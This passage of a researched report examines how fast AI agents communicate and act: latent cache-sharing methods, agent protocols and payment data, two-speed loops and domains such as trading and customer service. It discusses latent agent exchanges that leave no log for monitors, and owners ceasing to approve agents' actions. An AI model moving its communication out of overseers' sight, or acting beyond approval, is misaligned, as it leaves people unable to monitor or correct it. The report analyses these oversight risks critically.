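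On average, Cache-to-Cache was 2.5 times as fast as communication in text and about 3 to 5% more accurate. In one test, which used two tiny models on multiple-choice questions, the second model took 308 milliseconds to answer alone. With written advice from the first, it took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the first spent 1,312 writing 80 tokens. With the first model's cache instead, it took 445 milliseconds. Consulting the first model therefore added 137 milliseconds instead of 1,288.

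Much of that advantage came from slow writing. The first model produced 61 tokens a second on an older GPU, and at 750 tokens a second the same advice would take 107 milliseconds to write. Faster hardware would also speed up the exchange of caches, but short messages would take so little time to write that sharing caches could save much less. Sharing caches is more useful when agents would otherwise write long explanations to each other.

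*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a method that also removes the written reasoning. At each step, the software takes the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces, applies a simple conversion, and feeds the result back into the model in place of a token. After up to 80 of these steps, the agent passes its whole cache to the next agent, which puts it in front of its own and continues. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic and a refiner work this way in turn, and only the fourth agent, the solver, writes any text.

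Zou and colleagues report that, across nine sets of questions in science, mathematics, general knowledge and programming, LatentMAS was 4 to 4.3 times as fast as the same agents communicating in text, and wrote 71 to 84% fewer tokens. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6%, but not in every test. On one set of easy science questions, a model with 8 billion weights scored 98.8% with LatentMAS and 99.1% with text. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, internal states can carry reasoning hundreds of times as efficiently as text, but that figure refers to how much information each step can hold, not to speed.

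Either method requires control over both models' internals. In LatentMAS the agents run the same model. Cache-to-Cache works across model families, but it requires training a converter for each pair. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that needs no training, but it works only with models whose caches have the same dimensions. Cache-to-Cache also requires both models to be given the same text. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) point out in *Latent Cache Flow* that this makes it useless for agents that have different information. Their own method sends a compressed summary of the information the receiver lacks. In early experiments it was 8.5 times as fast as text.

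Agents with different owners face obstacles to exchanging caches beyond access. Customers of the leading commercial models receive text, not caches. A2A messages can contain raw data, so two companies running compatible open models could in principle send caches to each other, but the files are large. The 1 GB of context assumed earlier for each user would take 0.8 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, longer than a fast model needs to write a paragraph. A cache also reflects what the agent has read, which in a negotiation may include the highest price its owner will pay. Companies are therefore much more likely to use these methods within their own teams of agents than with competitors.

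A person could not read the exchange within such a team at any speed. A person who falls behind a written conversation can search the log later, and an automated monitor can scan it, but the planner, critic and refiner in LatentMAS leave no written log. Their supervisor sees the solver's answer but not how the other agents arrived at it, and a monitor that checks every token, like OpenAI's, would have almost nothing to check. A supervisor could have another program translate the internal states into words, but would have to trust the translation.

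### How much do agents with different owners deal with one another?

The protocol bodies describe wide adoption. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (April 2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations, up from just over 50 a year earlier, and reported use in supply chains, insurance and finance. The most concrete example, reported by the Agentic AI Foundation, is Huawei's adoption of A2A as the standard link between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and the agents in other companies' apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat so that people can start messages and calls through Celia.

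That is communication between different owners' agents, potentially on a very large scale, but neither body reports the number of tasks or messages. A company can support a standard without sending anything over it. A request to place a call is a command and involves no negotiation.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million domains on the public internet for A2A agents and found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This count is certainly too low for A2A as a whole, because they accepted only cards with all the fields that version 1.0 requires, and earlier versions arranged some of these differently. The search would also miss agents inside company networks, on phones or in private registries. The count is still the best available measure of how many businesses offer an agent that any outside agent can contact, and by that measure hardly any do.

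Tools are far more common. *MCP-Eco* (2026) lists 78,302 projects that appear to be MCP servers. Many may be abandoned or private experiments, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 310 working cards. Still, a difference this large is consistent with agents mostly using software and rarely interacting with other agents.

Payments leave better records, because x402 transfers appear on public blockchains. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 280 days of them, up to June 2026. On Base, the main blockchain in the study, it found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, or about 490,000 a day at an average of 32 cents. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other transfer authorised the same way, so Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that known facilitators had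 submitted. Without that filter, the total value would have been $772 million.

They then traced where the money went:

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed loop | 21% | 54% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked group of wallets | 64% | 17% |
| Unattributed: the money reached somebody outside any known group | 15% | 29% |

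Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. Such campaigns are cheap to run because the facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees. They are cautious about interpreting the internal payments, because a legitimate company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might produce the same pattern.

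The unattributed payments come to about 73,000 a day, less than one a second worldwide. Their value, $12.8 million, is a generous estimate of real trade, because some of the wallets may have links that Ling and colleagues could not find. Only $188,000, about $670 a day, demonstrably reached a service listed in the protocol's main catalogue. Real trade through x402 on Base probably lies between these totals, though it could be a little higher than $12.8 million if some of the internal payments were genuine purchases.

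Even the genuine payments are weak evidence about whether agents negotiate. Most services in the catalogue charge a fixed price, which the buyer's software either pays or doesn't. Money flowed almost entirely one way, from groups of paying wallets to a central recipient. A normal billing system would produce the same pattern, so it isn't suspicious, but a market of bargaining agents would look different. Two agents could still negotiate through A2A before paying, and the blockchain would show only the payment. x402 has an option that lets the final price vary, but the eleven recipients that offered it had earned at most $1,041 between them.

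## Can language models hand fast decisions to quicker programs?

The script that makes an x402 payment doesn't need a language model when it pays. A company can go further and have a model decide how a program should behave, then let the program interact with the outside world at its own speed, so that the model's writing speed matters much less.

This arrangement is a two-speed loop. A slow model studies what has happened, reasons for as long as it needs and revises a set of instructions. A program or a quicker model applies those instructions to each event as it arrives, and the results go back to the slow model for the next revision.

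An online shop could have a language model review sales every five minutes and rewrite a pricing rule, which a program applies 10 milliseconds after a rival changes its price. The rule might be to undercut the cheapest rival by 1% but never go below $40. If a rival uses the same setup and both start at about $100, the two programs reach $40 after about 90 cuts, in less than a second. The models may not review sales again for another five minutes.

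The shops would cross the reaction threshold even if each model took a minute to reason, because their programs respond to each other a hundred times a second. They also cross the intervention threshold if customers' orders at $40 are binding, because the owners can put the price back up but can't undo the sales.

### Agents that write their own routines

In the Agora protocol, agents write the quicker programs themselves. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tour company's agent that repeatedly asks a weather agent for forecasts. At first the two agents exchange ordinary sentences, so both have to run a language model for every request. They then agree on a fixed format in which the request gives a place and a date, and the reply gives the temperature, the rainfall and one of four words for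 the weather.

The agents record the format in a plain-text protocol document, and each writes a routine, an ordinary piece of code, to handle its own side. Later requests carry a short identifier computed from the document's text, which the receiver uses to choose the right routine. If a routine fails, the agents go back to sentences. Negotiating the format and writing the routines cost $0.043, compared with $0.020 for one exchange in sentences, so the setup pays for itself by the third use.

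Marro and colleagues also ran a network of 100 agents built on three models. Fifteen offered services such as taxis and hotel rooms, and the other 85 were assistants that sent them 1,000 requests. The models cost $36.23 when every exchange was in natural language and $7.67 with Agora, where the number of model calls fell as agents shared protocol documents. To fill a food order, a restaurant's agent called a delivery agent, which checked the roads with a traffic agent, though none of them had information about the whole chain.

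These results are about cost, but timings by Sinha and colleagues allow a rough estimate of speed. Their A2A requests without a language model took 32 to 69 milliseconds. Two routines exchanging weather data should take about that long, plus the time to look up the forecast. The exchange is this fast only if both agents use routines. Agora also allows one agent to use a routine while the other uses a model, and that exchange is as slow as the model.

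The test was easy in some respects. Marro and colleagues set up the connections between the agents, and the agents were filling requests, not bargaining. A protocol document can specify the format of an offer, but each agent would still need code to decide how much to offer.

Companies have since mostly backed A2A, but *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a review of agent protocols, still presents the routines as Agora's way of making repeated exchanges cheaper. The idea probably no longer depends on Agora, because any agent that can write and run code can turn a recurring exchange into a script.

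### A slow teacher and a fast player

The fast part can also be a model that follows written instructions. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 tasks in six types of video game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The game keeps running while a model works out its answer, and the character carries on with its last action. Scores from 0 to 100 measure progress towards each game's target.

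GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 19 seconds per response and scored 1.51. Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI, took 0.52 seconds and scored 13.51. When the games were paused during each response, Sol did better than Jev in five of the six games, so Sol's main problem was that its good moves arrived too late.

Pan and colleagues then made Sol the teacher and Jev the student. After Jev had played some practice tasks, Sol studied its failures, returned to saved moments in the games and tried other moves with the clock paused or slowed. Sol drafted short rules, such as releasing the jump button in Mario before jumping again. Jev tried these at full speed, and Sol revised them. The new rules replaced the old ones only if they raised Jev's average score on separate validation tasks. During play, Jev acted without help from Sol.

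On tasks that neither model had practiced on, Jev's score rose to 19.35 after one round and 24.19 after two. The second round's rules lowered validation scores in Mario and in Temple, an obstacle-dodging game, so Jev kept the first round's rules for those two games.

When Sol wrote rules only from records of Jev's failures, without any practice, Jev scored 13.08, slightly less than with its original instructions. Practice by only the teacher or only the student also made little difference. Pan and colleagues did not give every version the same amount of practice, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a slow model has to test its rules at the speed at which the fast one will use them.

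Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs saved states or an environment that can be reset. This is a serious limitation outside games. A market can't be reset, so the shop in the pricing example would have to test each new rule on simulated rivals or real customers.

Writing the rules was a small part of the work. Over both rounds, Sol produced about 49,000 tokens, which would take 15 minutes at 54 tokens a second, and model fees for the whole process came to $24.39. The score of 24 is still far below the target of 100, but the same rules also raised the score of another decision model, StartLux 4B, from 12.22 to 25.05. A larger StartLux model improved on average but got worse at two games. One slow model can therefore set the behaviour of many fast ones, and any mistake in its rules can spread to all of them.

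### Models that choose without writing

A decision model saves time by reading the question without writing out an answer. The software gives it a situation, a question and a list of options labelled A, B, C and so on. In a single pass, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The software keeps only the labels' probabilities and scales them up to total 100%. If the model gives 57% to A, 38% to B and 5% to everything else, the software reports 60% for A and 40% for B.

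Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues used this method to get decisions from two ordinary open models without retraining them (*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, 2026). Other decision models have an extra component trained to score the options. "System One" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

Less is known about the main commercial services. TypeSafe released Jev in early access in September 2026. Jev can choose from up to 255 options, rate something on a scale, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe trains it so that answers given a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. OpenAI released a rival, the Decisions API, in beta on October 6, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI advertised it as ten times as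 fast as its standard service. It became generally available on October 22 and accepts up to 400 questions in one request. Neither company discloses whether its model reasons before it answers.

*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models on 2,919 tasks, with scores that emphasise the hardest ones, and timed the open models on a single H100 chip. The table's time for Jev comes from Deußer and colleagues, who tested a slightly older version, and its time for OpenAI Decisions comes from Tang and colleagues.

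| Model | Average time per decision | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laya (0.4 billion weights) | 6 ms | 30.9 |
| StartLux Instant (4 billion) | 35 ms | 59.0 |
| GLiDE (27 billion) | 113 ms | 70.2 |
| Jev | 360 ms, including the network | 60.4 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 1.1 s, including the network | 53.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning | Tens of times longer than the open models | 79.7 |

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, says specialised decision models can respond in 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with 500 milliseconds to 5 seconds for models that write text. Li and colleagues' measurements support that range for small models, but the best-scoring models took over 100 milliseconds. Even so, two agents that exchanged structured choices through GLiDE could answer each other several times a second.

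Skipping the reasoning lowers scores. OpenAI Decisions runs on Luna but scored 26 points lower than Luna did with reasoning. Decision models did about as well as Luna at recognising emotions, answering general-knowledge questions and judging whether a document was relevant, but much worse at mathematics, science and code. On the mathematics tasks, a StartLux model scored 50.8 without reasoning and 92.5 with it. A decision model could therefore recognise that a rival's message is an offer far more reliably than it could work out whether a complicated offer is profitable.

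Cost is also unlikely to limit how often an agent makes these decisions. Deußer and colleagues paid $9.15 for 346,009 requests to Jev, or about 38,000 decisions per dollar.

### Is this just automation?

One could object that this isn't language-model agents interacting at machine speed. Companies have used fast programs for decades, including those that traded during the stock market's ultrafast crashes. If scripts set the prices, the fast interaction is between the scripts, and the language model only writes them, as human programmers did before.

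The objection holds for some uses of these tools, which are conventional automation with a better way of reading messages. In an example from TypeSafe, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether the customer is eligible and applies a limit. The developers choose the question Jev answers and set the limit.

Whether the objection holds elsewhere depends on who writes the fast part, who puts it into use and how often it changes.

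| Example | Who writes the fast part | Who or what approves it | When it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds with Jev | Developers | Developers | When the developers update it |
| Agora's 100-agent test | The agents | The agents | When an exchange recurs often enough |
| *The World Won't Wait* | GPT-6.1 Sol | A score on validation tasks | After a round of practice |
| Invented pricing rule | A language model | Nobody | Every five minutes |

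If an engineer reviews a rule that a model wrote and leaves it in place for a month, the model has only saved the engineer the work of writing it. But a rule that changes every five minutes has 96 versions in an eight-hour day. An owner who spent five minutes checking each version would do nothing else, and if each version had to wait for the check, it would be out of date by the time it took effect. The owner will probably stop checking, and the model then controls how the shop behaves even though it never sets a price itself.

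Decision models weaken the objection further, because many of them are language models that don't generate text. GLiDE and several others build on Qwen, a family of ordinary language models. Two agents that use them to respond to each other would literally be language-model agents interacting at machine speed.

Companies can already buy the parts needed to run such a loop without people. OpenAI's service for developers has let agents schedule their own follow-up work since October 23. Since October 30, it has also let customers have a model approve or deny an agent's requests to use tools. With these features, a company could leave the slow part to run by itself, but their availability doesn't show how many companies do. Agora's agents and Pan's game players worked in researchers' test environments, so there is still little evidence of two-speed loops between real competitors.

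### What the fast part cannot do

A fast program cannot detect when its instructions no longer make sense, and a decision model is not much better at this. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and gave it the full history of its actions at every step. It completed 35% of the games. Nearly 45% of its steps repeated one of the previous two steps with the same result. In 21 of the 134 games, it took the same useless action at least ten times in a row. At Jev's average speed, ten actions take under four seconds.

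Jev's first decisions were much better than its later ones. In a game of finding and moving objects on a grid, it matched the reference player on 52% of first moves but only 7% from the seventh move on. Qwen, also answering in a single pass, completed 54.5% of the ALFWorld games and repeated itself less, so some of the weakness is specific to Jev. But Qwen also got stuck in loops in the grid game.

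The usual safeguard is to let the software act when the model is confident and send other cases to a person, as *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) describes. This suits single decisions, for which Jev's probabilities are fairly accurate. In ALFWorld, however, Jev gave its chosen actions an average probability of 43%, but they matched the expert player's only 18% of the time. Part of that gap exists because the expert searched in a fixed order, and other orders could be just as good. Still, a confidence threshold tuned on single decisions could let through too many bad decisions in a long exchange.

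Asking the model again is a weak check. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that reordering the same options can turn a correct choice into a wrong one. Voting across several orders corrects few of Jev's errors, and it cannot reveal an error that occurs in every order. Decision models also must choose from the list they are given, even if the slow model left out the right option. When Li and colleagues removed the correct answer, some models usually detected that it was missing, while others did little better than chance.

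The number of times the fast part repeats a mistake is simple to estimate:

> repeated errors = wrong actions per second × seconds until somebody corrects the rule

If the pricing program applies a faulty rule 100 times a second, it makes 30,000 bad price changes before the model's next review. If the model misses the fault and a person takes an hour to find it, the total is 360,000. Pan and colleagues similarly warn that a fast model can apply harmful instructions repeatedly before people intervene.

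The slow part can prevent some of these errors by doing more of the reasoning in advance. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, Jev moved towards the goal in all but 2 of 4,354 decisions, even though a safer move led away from it in about half of them. The problem largely disappeared when the description of each option included where the move could end. Deußer and colleagues recommend that the surrounding software, rather than the decision model, keep track of what has already failed. A counter that halts the program after three identical failures would run at full speed, but it would catch only the kinds of failure it was written to count. Similarly, the $40 floor in the pricing example limits the loss on each sale but not the number of sales.

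## Which domains are likely to get there first?

The two shops whose programs drove a price down to $40 in less than a second had a reason to be fast, since each rival could respond at once and customers could buy at whatever price they saw. Most of the work that companies give to agents involves waiting, such as for someone to sign a contract or for tests on a code change to finish. How soon agents interact faster than people can follow therefore depends on the domain as well as on the models.

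### Five tests

The same questions apply to every domain:

- How much does an owner gain if the agent acts faster?
- Does the situation reach the agent as data, or does somebody have to go and look?
- Can software check the result?
- Can anyone undo the action afterwards?
- Does a person have to approve it?

Owners are more likely to move towards the reaction threshold when they gain a lot from speed and all the information arrives as data. Automatic checks matter more for the reading threshold, because they let an owner accept work that nobody has read. Requiring a person's approval keeps agents below the intervention threshold, however fast they are, as long as that person understands what they are approving.

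Owners are more willing to let an agent act alone if they can undo what it does, so they will probably stop requiring approval for reversible actions first. But intervening late still helps in those cases. Owners will usually keep requiring approval for irreversible actions longer, except where waiting would make the action worthless, as in fast trading.

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and the last column covers only what systems already do in ordinary use.

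| Domain | Gain from speed | Arrives as data? | Automatic check? | Can be undone? | Person approves? | Thresholds crossed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software development | Medium | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Often, before release | Reading, by language-model agents |
| Running online services | High during an outage | Yes | Partly | Often | Usually | Reaction, by conventional programs |
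| Placing trades | Very high | Yes | Yes | No | No | Reaction and intervention, by conventional programs |
| Financial research | Medium | Mostly | Slowly | Yes, until someone trades | Usually | None shown |
| Advertising auctions | High, up to the deadline | Yes | Yes | No, but each bid is tiny | No | Reaction, by conventional programs |
| Shopping and procurement | Low, except for scarce goods | Partly | Partly | Often | Usually | None, apart from tiny payments |
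| Customer service | High, up to the pace of speech | Mostly | Poorly | Partly | Rarely for answers | Reading, on an estimate |
| Social platforms for agents | Very low | Yes | No | Partly | No | Reading, for the platform as a whole |

Language models are most likely to start acting in under a second in news trading. Operating online services is the most likely domain for them to routinely take consequential actions before anyone can intervene. There is no clear evidence that either has happened yet.

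OpenAI is testing Ultrafast for incident response, financial research and security, customer support and voice, commerce, and live research, which gives some idea of where buyers want speed. Its sign-up page, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, adds agents for software developers. OpenAI describes no use in which one company's agent bargains with another's, and in most of them a person, such as a caller, shopper or engineer, is waiting for the answer. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. With Ultrafast they expect to fit several rounds into a working day, and they still look at the results between rounds.

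This is evidence of demand, but OpenAI chose the uses and the first customers. A seller's list also reflects what it hopes to sell.

### Writing software and keeping it running

Software development meets most of the criteria. Code is already text, automated tests catch many mistakes, and developers keep every earlier version. Software development also has the best evidence that agents already write more than people can read in daily work. In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, engineers' and researchers' agents wrote about ten times as much as those employees could have read.

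Faster models may lead some developers to follow an agent's work more closely again. Er quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to switch to something else. Er expects staff to use Ultrafast for the few problems that deserve their full attention and to run routine jobs in parallel on the standard service. Someone who follows a single fast agent probably understands its work better than someone who switches between ten slow ones. They still can't read everything, because at 750 tokens a second the agent writes about 140 times as fast as they read.

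Coding agents would gain little from crossing the reaction threshold. A test run often takes minutes, so replying to another agent in half a second instead of five saves almost no time overall.

Whether coding agents cross the intervention threshold depends on how a company releases software. If an engineer has to approve each release, people control the timing. But many companies release changes automatically once the tests pass, a practice older than coding agents. At these companies, an agent's change can reach customers before anyone has read it. Engineers can usually restore the previous version within minutes, but may not be able to recover data that the faulty version deleted.

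The tasks are also getting longer, which leaves fewer natural points for a person to check in. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that the length of software task the latest models could complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Breeden thought that growth might since have become even faster. Doubling every four months is an eightfold increase in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

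Speed is much more valuable in running an online service. A company that promises its customers 99.9% availability can be offline for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At 99.99% it has 4.3 minutes, which an engineer could use up just by waking, logging in and reading the alert. Conventional programs already restart failed machines and redirect traffic within seconds, but they can't diagnose unfamiliar faults, which is the work companies want language models to do.

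During real outages, teams at OpenAI use Ultrafast to read logs, trace the fault, suggest what to check next and prepare a fix. Engineers "remain responsible for judgment and deployment", so by this description the agents have not crossed the intervention threshold. OpenAI doesn't say how much time this saves.

Companies will find it hard to keep that arrangement everywhere. Suppose a model diagnoses a fault in one minute and an engineer takes five to confirm it. A company with an allowance of 4.3 minutes will have used it up before the fix begins. The obvious compromise is to let the agent take easily reversed steps, such as restoring yesterday's version, and to require an engineer's approval for the rest. Even those steps carry some risk at a large provider. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on November 26, cites recent outages at Google Cloud and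 Microsoft as examples of how trouble at one provider can affect many firms at once.

The same incentive is stronger in computer security, because the attacker sets the pace. UK Finance (2026), a banking industry body, reported in July that the Bank of England expected the most advanced AI to shorten the time firms have to deal with weaknesses in their systems. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, likewise describes a "narrowing response window". Er presents Ultrafast as a way for defenders to keep up. Waiting for approval gives the attacker more time, so security teams have good reason to let software isolate a suspect machine before a person investigates. These sources give reason to expect both attackers and defenders to act faster, but they don't measure how often language models already act in defence without a person involved.

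### Trading

Trading programs crossed the reaction and intervention thresholds before modern language models existed. The fastest firms handle orders in microseconds, using simple rules that they sometimes build into a chip. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast takes 1.33 milliseconds to write one token, long enough for a program that responds in 10 microseconds to act 133 times. Language models are very unlikely to take over this trading work, which is mostly comparing a few numbers. Power grids similarly use conventional controllers to disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second.

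Language models are better suited to reading company reports, summarising news, and writing or testing trading strategies. OpenAI lists analysing market signals, assessing transactions and spotting suspicious activity among the financial uses of Ultrafast, but not placing orders. It also quotes an early customer from Jane Street, a large trading firm, but the quotation is about developers working alongside the model, not trades.

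News could connect the slow and fast parts of trading. A person needs about five seconds to read a 20-word headline. In that time, StartLux Instant, a small decision model that takes 35 milliseconds per decision, could judge whether each of about 140 headlines was good or bad for a share price. An ordinary program could trade on each judgment, and other firms' programs would respond to the new price within microseconds. A single decision by the language model could therefore set off a chain of trades that nobody could stop in time.

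A language model that trades on news needs no approval, the news arrives as text, and one good trade would pay for many decisions. Decision models are also good at judging headlines. Programs traded on news before language models existed, using cruder ways of scoring words. Trading firms keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how many have switched to language models. Even if most had, conventional programs would probably still account for most of the interactions in the market.

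### What financial authorities expect

Financial authorities grew more worried about agents between 2025 and late 2026. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* treated agents as one of several uses of AI that firms could manage with appropriate controls. That October, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He did name herding, where many traders do the same thing at once, as a possible risk.

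In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", because financial firms intended to deploy more advanced AI, and it asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*). Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was running simulations and that it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

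Breeden went further in a June speech, saying that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that keeping a person in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", as reported by Seers (2026). This is a notable forecast about the intervention threshold from a regulator, because it assumes that firms will drop at least some approvals.

The warnings became more specific in November, when Hall said that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of offers to buy and sell (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes a similar concern about agents at different institutions responding to the same information. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr worried about traders who rely on a few models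 trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

Most of these dangers don't require agents to be fast. If a hundred funds ask the same model whether to sell, they may all sell on the same afternoon, even if each takes an hour to decide. Slowing the models down would make such a sell-off easier to stop but wouldn't prevent it.

Barr's other warning, about bank runs, is a good example. Customers with deposits above the insured limit gain by leaving a failing bank early, because the bank may run out of cash to pay those who come later. Suppose 100,000 of them each have an agent that checks the news every ten minutes and takes another minute to decide. If all the agents decide to move the money, they will all have asked to do so within eleven minutes of the news. The bank's managers would have little time to find out what is wrong, even though no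 agent reacted in under a second. This is a prediction about what customers might allow agents to do, and neither Barr's warning nor the example shows that many have done so.

The actual market falls of autumn 2026 had more familiar causes. When shares in AI companies dropped after the US midterm elections, the November record attributed part of the fall to hedge funds reducing their borrowing. In South Korea, it cited exchange-traded funds that use borrowed money and have to sell when prices fall. The record discusses recent incidents that show how hard it is to control "multi-agent dynamics", but as a cyber and operational risk.

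Some warnings about "AI risk" in finance are not about agents. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) describes statements from three authorities, who cited high share valuations, private investors' growing use of borrowed money, and weak cyber defences. Only the weak cyber defences have much to do with how fast AI systems act.

### Advertising auctions

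When somebody opens a web page with advertising space, an exchange describes the space and the visitor to many bidders, collects their prices and shows the winner's advert. Bidders have about a tenth of a second to respond. Conventional programs have run these auctions for years, so the domain crossed the reaction threshold without language models. Every advert also appears before a person could object to the bid. But a bad bid costs a fraction of a cent, and the advertiser's daily budget limits the total, so the intervention threshold matters less here than in trading.

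GPT-6 Astra is far too slow to bid. Vercel lists a delay of 1.1 seconds for its fast mode, which is eleven times the deadline. Small decision models such as Laya and StartLux Instant can meet the deadline with time left for network delays. GLiDE is more accurate but would narrowly miss it.

Cost is a bigger obstacle than speed, because bidders lose most auctions. Suppose an advertiser wins one auction in a hundred and pays $2 for every thousand adverts shown. Showing a thousand adverts takes 100,000 bids. Deußer and colleagues paid about $1 for every 38,000 decisions from Jev. At that price, deciding on 100,000 bids would cost $2.63, more than the advertising space. Laya, making one decision every 6 milliseconds on a chip that rents for $4 an hour, would cost about 67 cents. Processing bids in batches would lower that cost, but a conventional program costs almost nothing.

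A language model would have to choose much better than the existing programs to be worth paying for on every bid. It is more useful in the two-speed design, where it helps the advertiser write the adverts, decide whom to reach and set the bidding program's rules before the auction.

### Shopping and procurement

The argument by Tomašev and colleagues for ever-faster bargaining assistants holds only if the bargaining has a deadline. Without one, a slow agent can try as many offers as a fast one but finishes later.

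For most purchases, the time saved by faster negotiation is trivial. If two companies' agents agree on a price for machine parts that take ten days to arrive, even the slowest version of the ten-message negotiation described earlier would take less than 0.03% of the time until delivery. Speed matters much more when the goods may run out, as with concert tickets or the last room in a hotel, and buyers already use ordinary scripts to get some of these.

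In OpenAI's commerce use case, the model interacts with a person. It answers questions, checks stock and sorts out checkout problems while a shopper is deciding whether to buy. A faster answer may save the sale, but the pace still depends on how long the shopper takes to decide.

Purchases between agents are mostly still pilots or predictions. Few businesses offer an agent that any outsider can contact, and much of the recorded traffic in automatic payments was fictitious. The genuine payments are the only part of commerce that may have crossed the intervention threshold. A script pays a few cents for some data, and the money is gone before anyone could stop it, but such payments are too small to count as consequential.

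Larger purchases will follow only if owners stop approving them one at a time. Breeden's speech, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists some open questions, including how users give consent "especially for multiple transactions" and who is liable when an agent buys the wrong thing. If owners approve a budget in advance, they see each purchase only after the agent has made it. A mistaken order for shoes is a nuisance, because the owner can return them, but a company may have to pay for custom-made parts it ordered by mistake.

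### Customer service and voice

Speed matters in customer service because callers notice a pause of a few seconds. But people speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, and once a model can generate its words faster than that, generating them even faster doesn't help the caller.

Buyers can instead use the extra speed for more reasoning, while the conversation still runs at the caller's pace. Suppose a caller will tolerate two seconds of silence, and the network and prefill take half a second. At Sol's standard speed of 54 tokens a second, the model has time for about 80 tokens of reasoning before it must speak. On Ultrafast it has time for about 1,100. This fits OpenAI's description of the model resolving complex problems during the conversation "even when finding the answer requires multiple steps or systems".

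Following the calls is harder for a supervisor. If a company's agents handle a hundred calls at once and speak half the time, they produce 7,500 words a minute, which is too much for 30 people to read between them. A call centre with human staff produces as much, and its supervisors never follow all of it either, but each employee understands their own call and can raise the alarm. When agents replace those employees, nobody raises the alarm unless the caller complains. On this estimate, a large automated call centre crosses the reading threshold, though the estimate is based on arithmetic rather than logs from real call centres.

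Software can't easily check whether an answer was right or a caller was satisfied, so it is riskier to leave the agent's output unread here than in domains where software can check it. Most answers have small consequences, and companies can require approval for large refunds, but they can't take back bad advice once the agent has spoken it.

OpenAI is testing Ultrafast with early customers in several areas, including customer support, in what it calls "real production environments", though it is still a preview. If callers start using their own agents to contact support, the calls will no longer have to keep to a human pace, and both sides could switch from speech to structured messages that take a fraction of a second.

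### A social network where only agents post

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is the largest public example of agents with different owners writing to one another. Only agents may post, but people can read the posts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days, an average of about two comments a second.

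The posts alone come to more than 2.5 million words a day, based on the average lengths that Zerhoudi and colleagues give for posts with and without responses. Reading them all would take over 20 full-time readers, so the site as a whole has crossed the reading threshold. That volume has not caused most owners to lose track of their own agents, because the average agent wrote only about 11 posts and 55 comments in the whole period.

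The averages over 40 days are safer to use than the figures for the busiest days. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a peak of 2.2 million comments in one day in early February, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which left out heavily repeated posts, counted only 1.8 million comments from the launch to February 8. The two counts can't both describe the same activity.

Reply times vary even more, partly because the studies measured different things. Among posts that received a comment, the median wait for the first was 55 seconds. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found that only 9.6% of comments in the first week received a direct reply, and the median wait for those replies was 4.55 seconds. *MoltGraph* (2026) found much slower exchanges, with medians of 7 minutes in the fastest of the site's busiest communities, 52 minutes in the general one and 20 hours in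 the cryptocurrency one.

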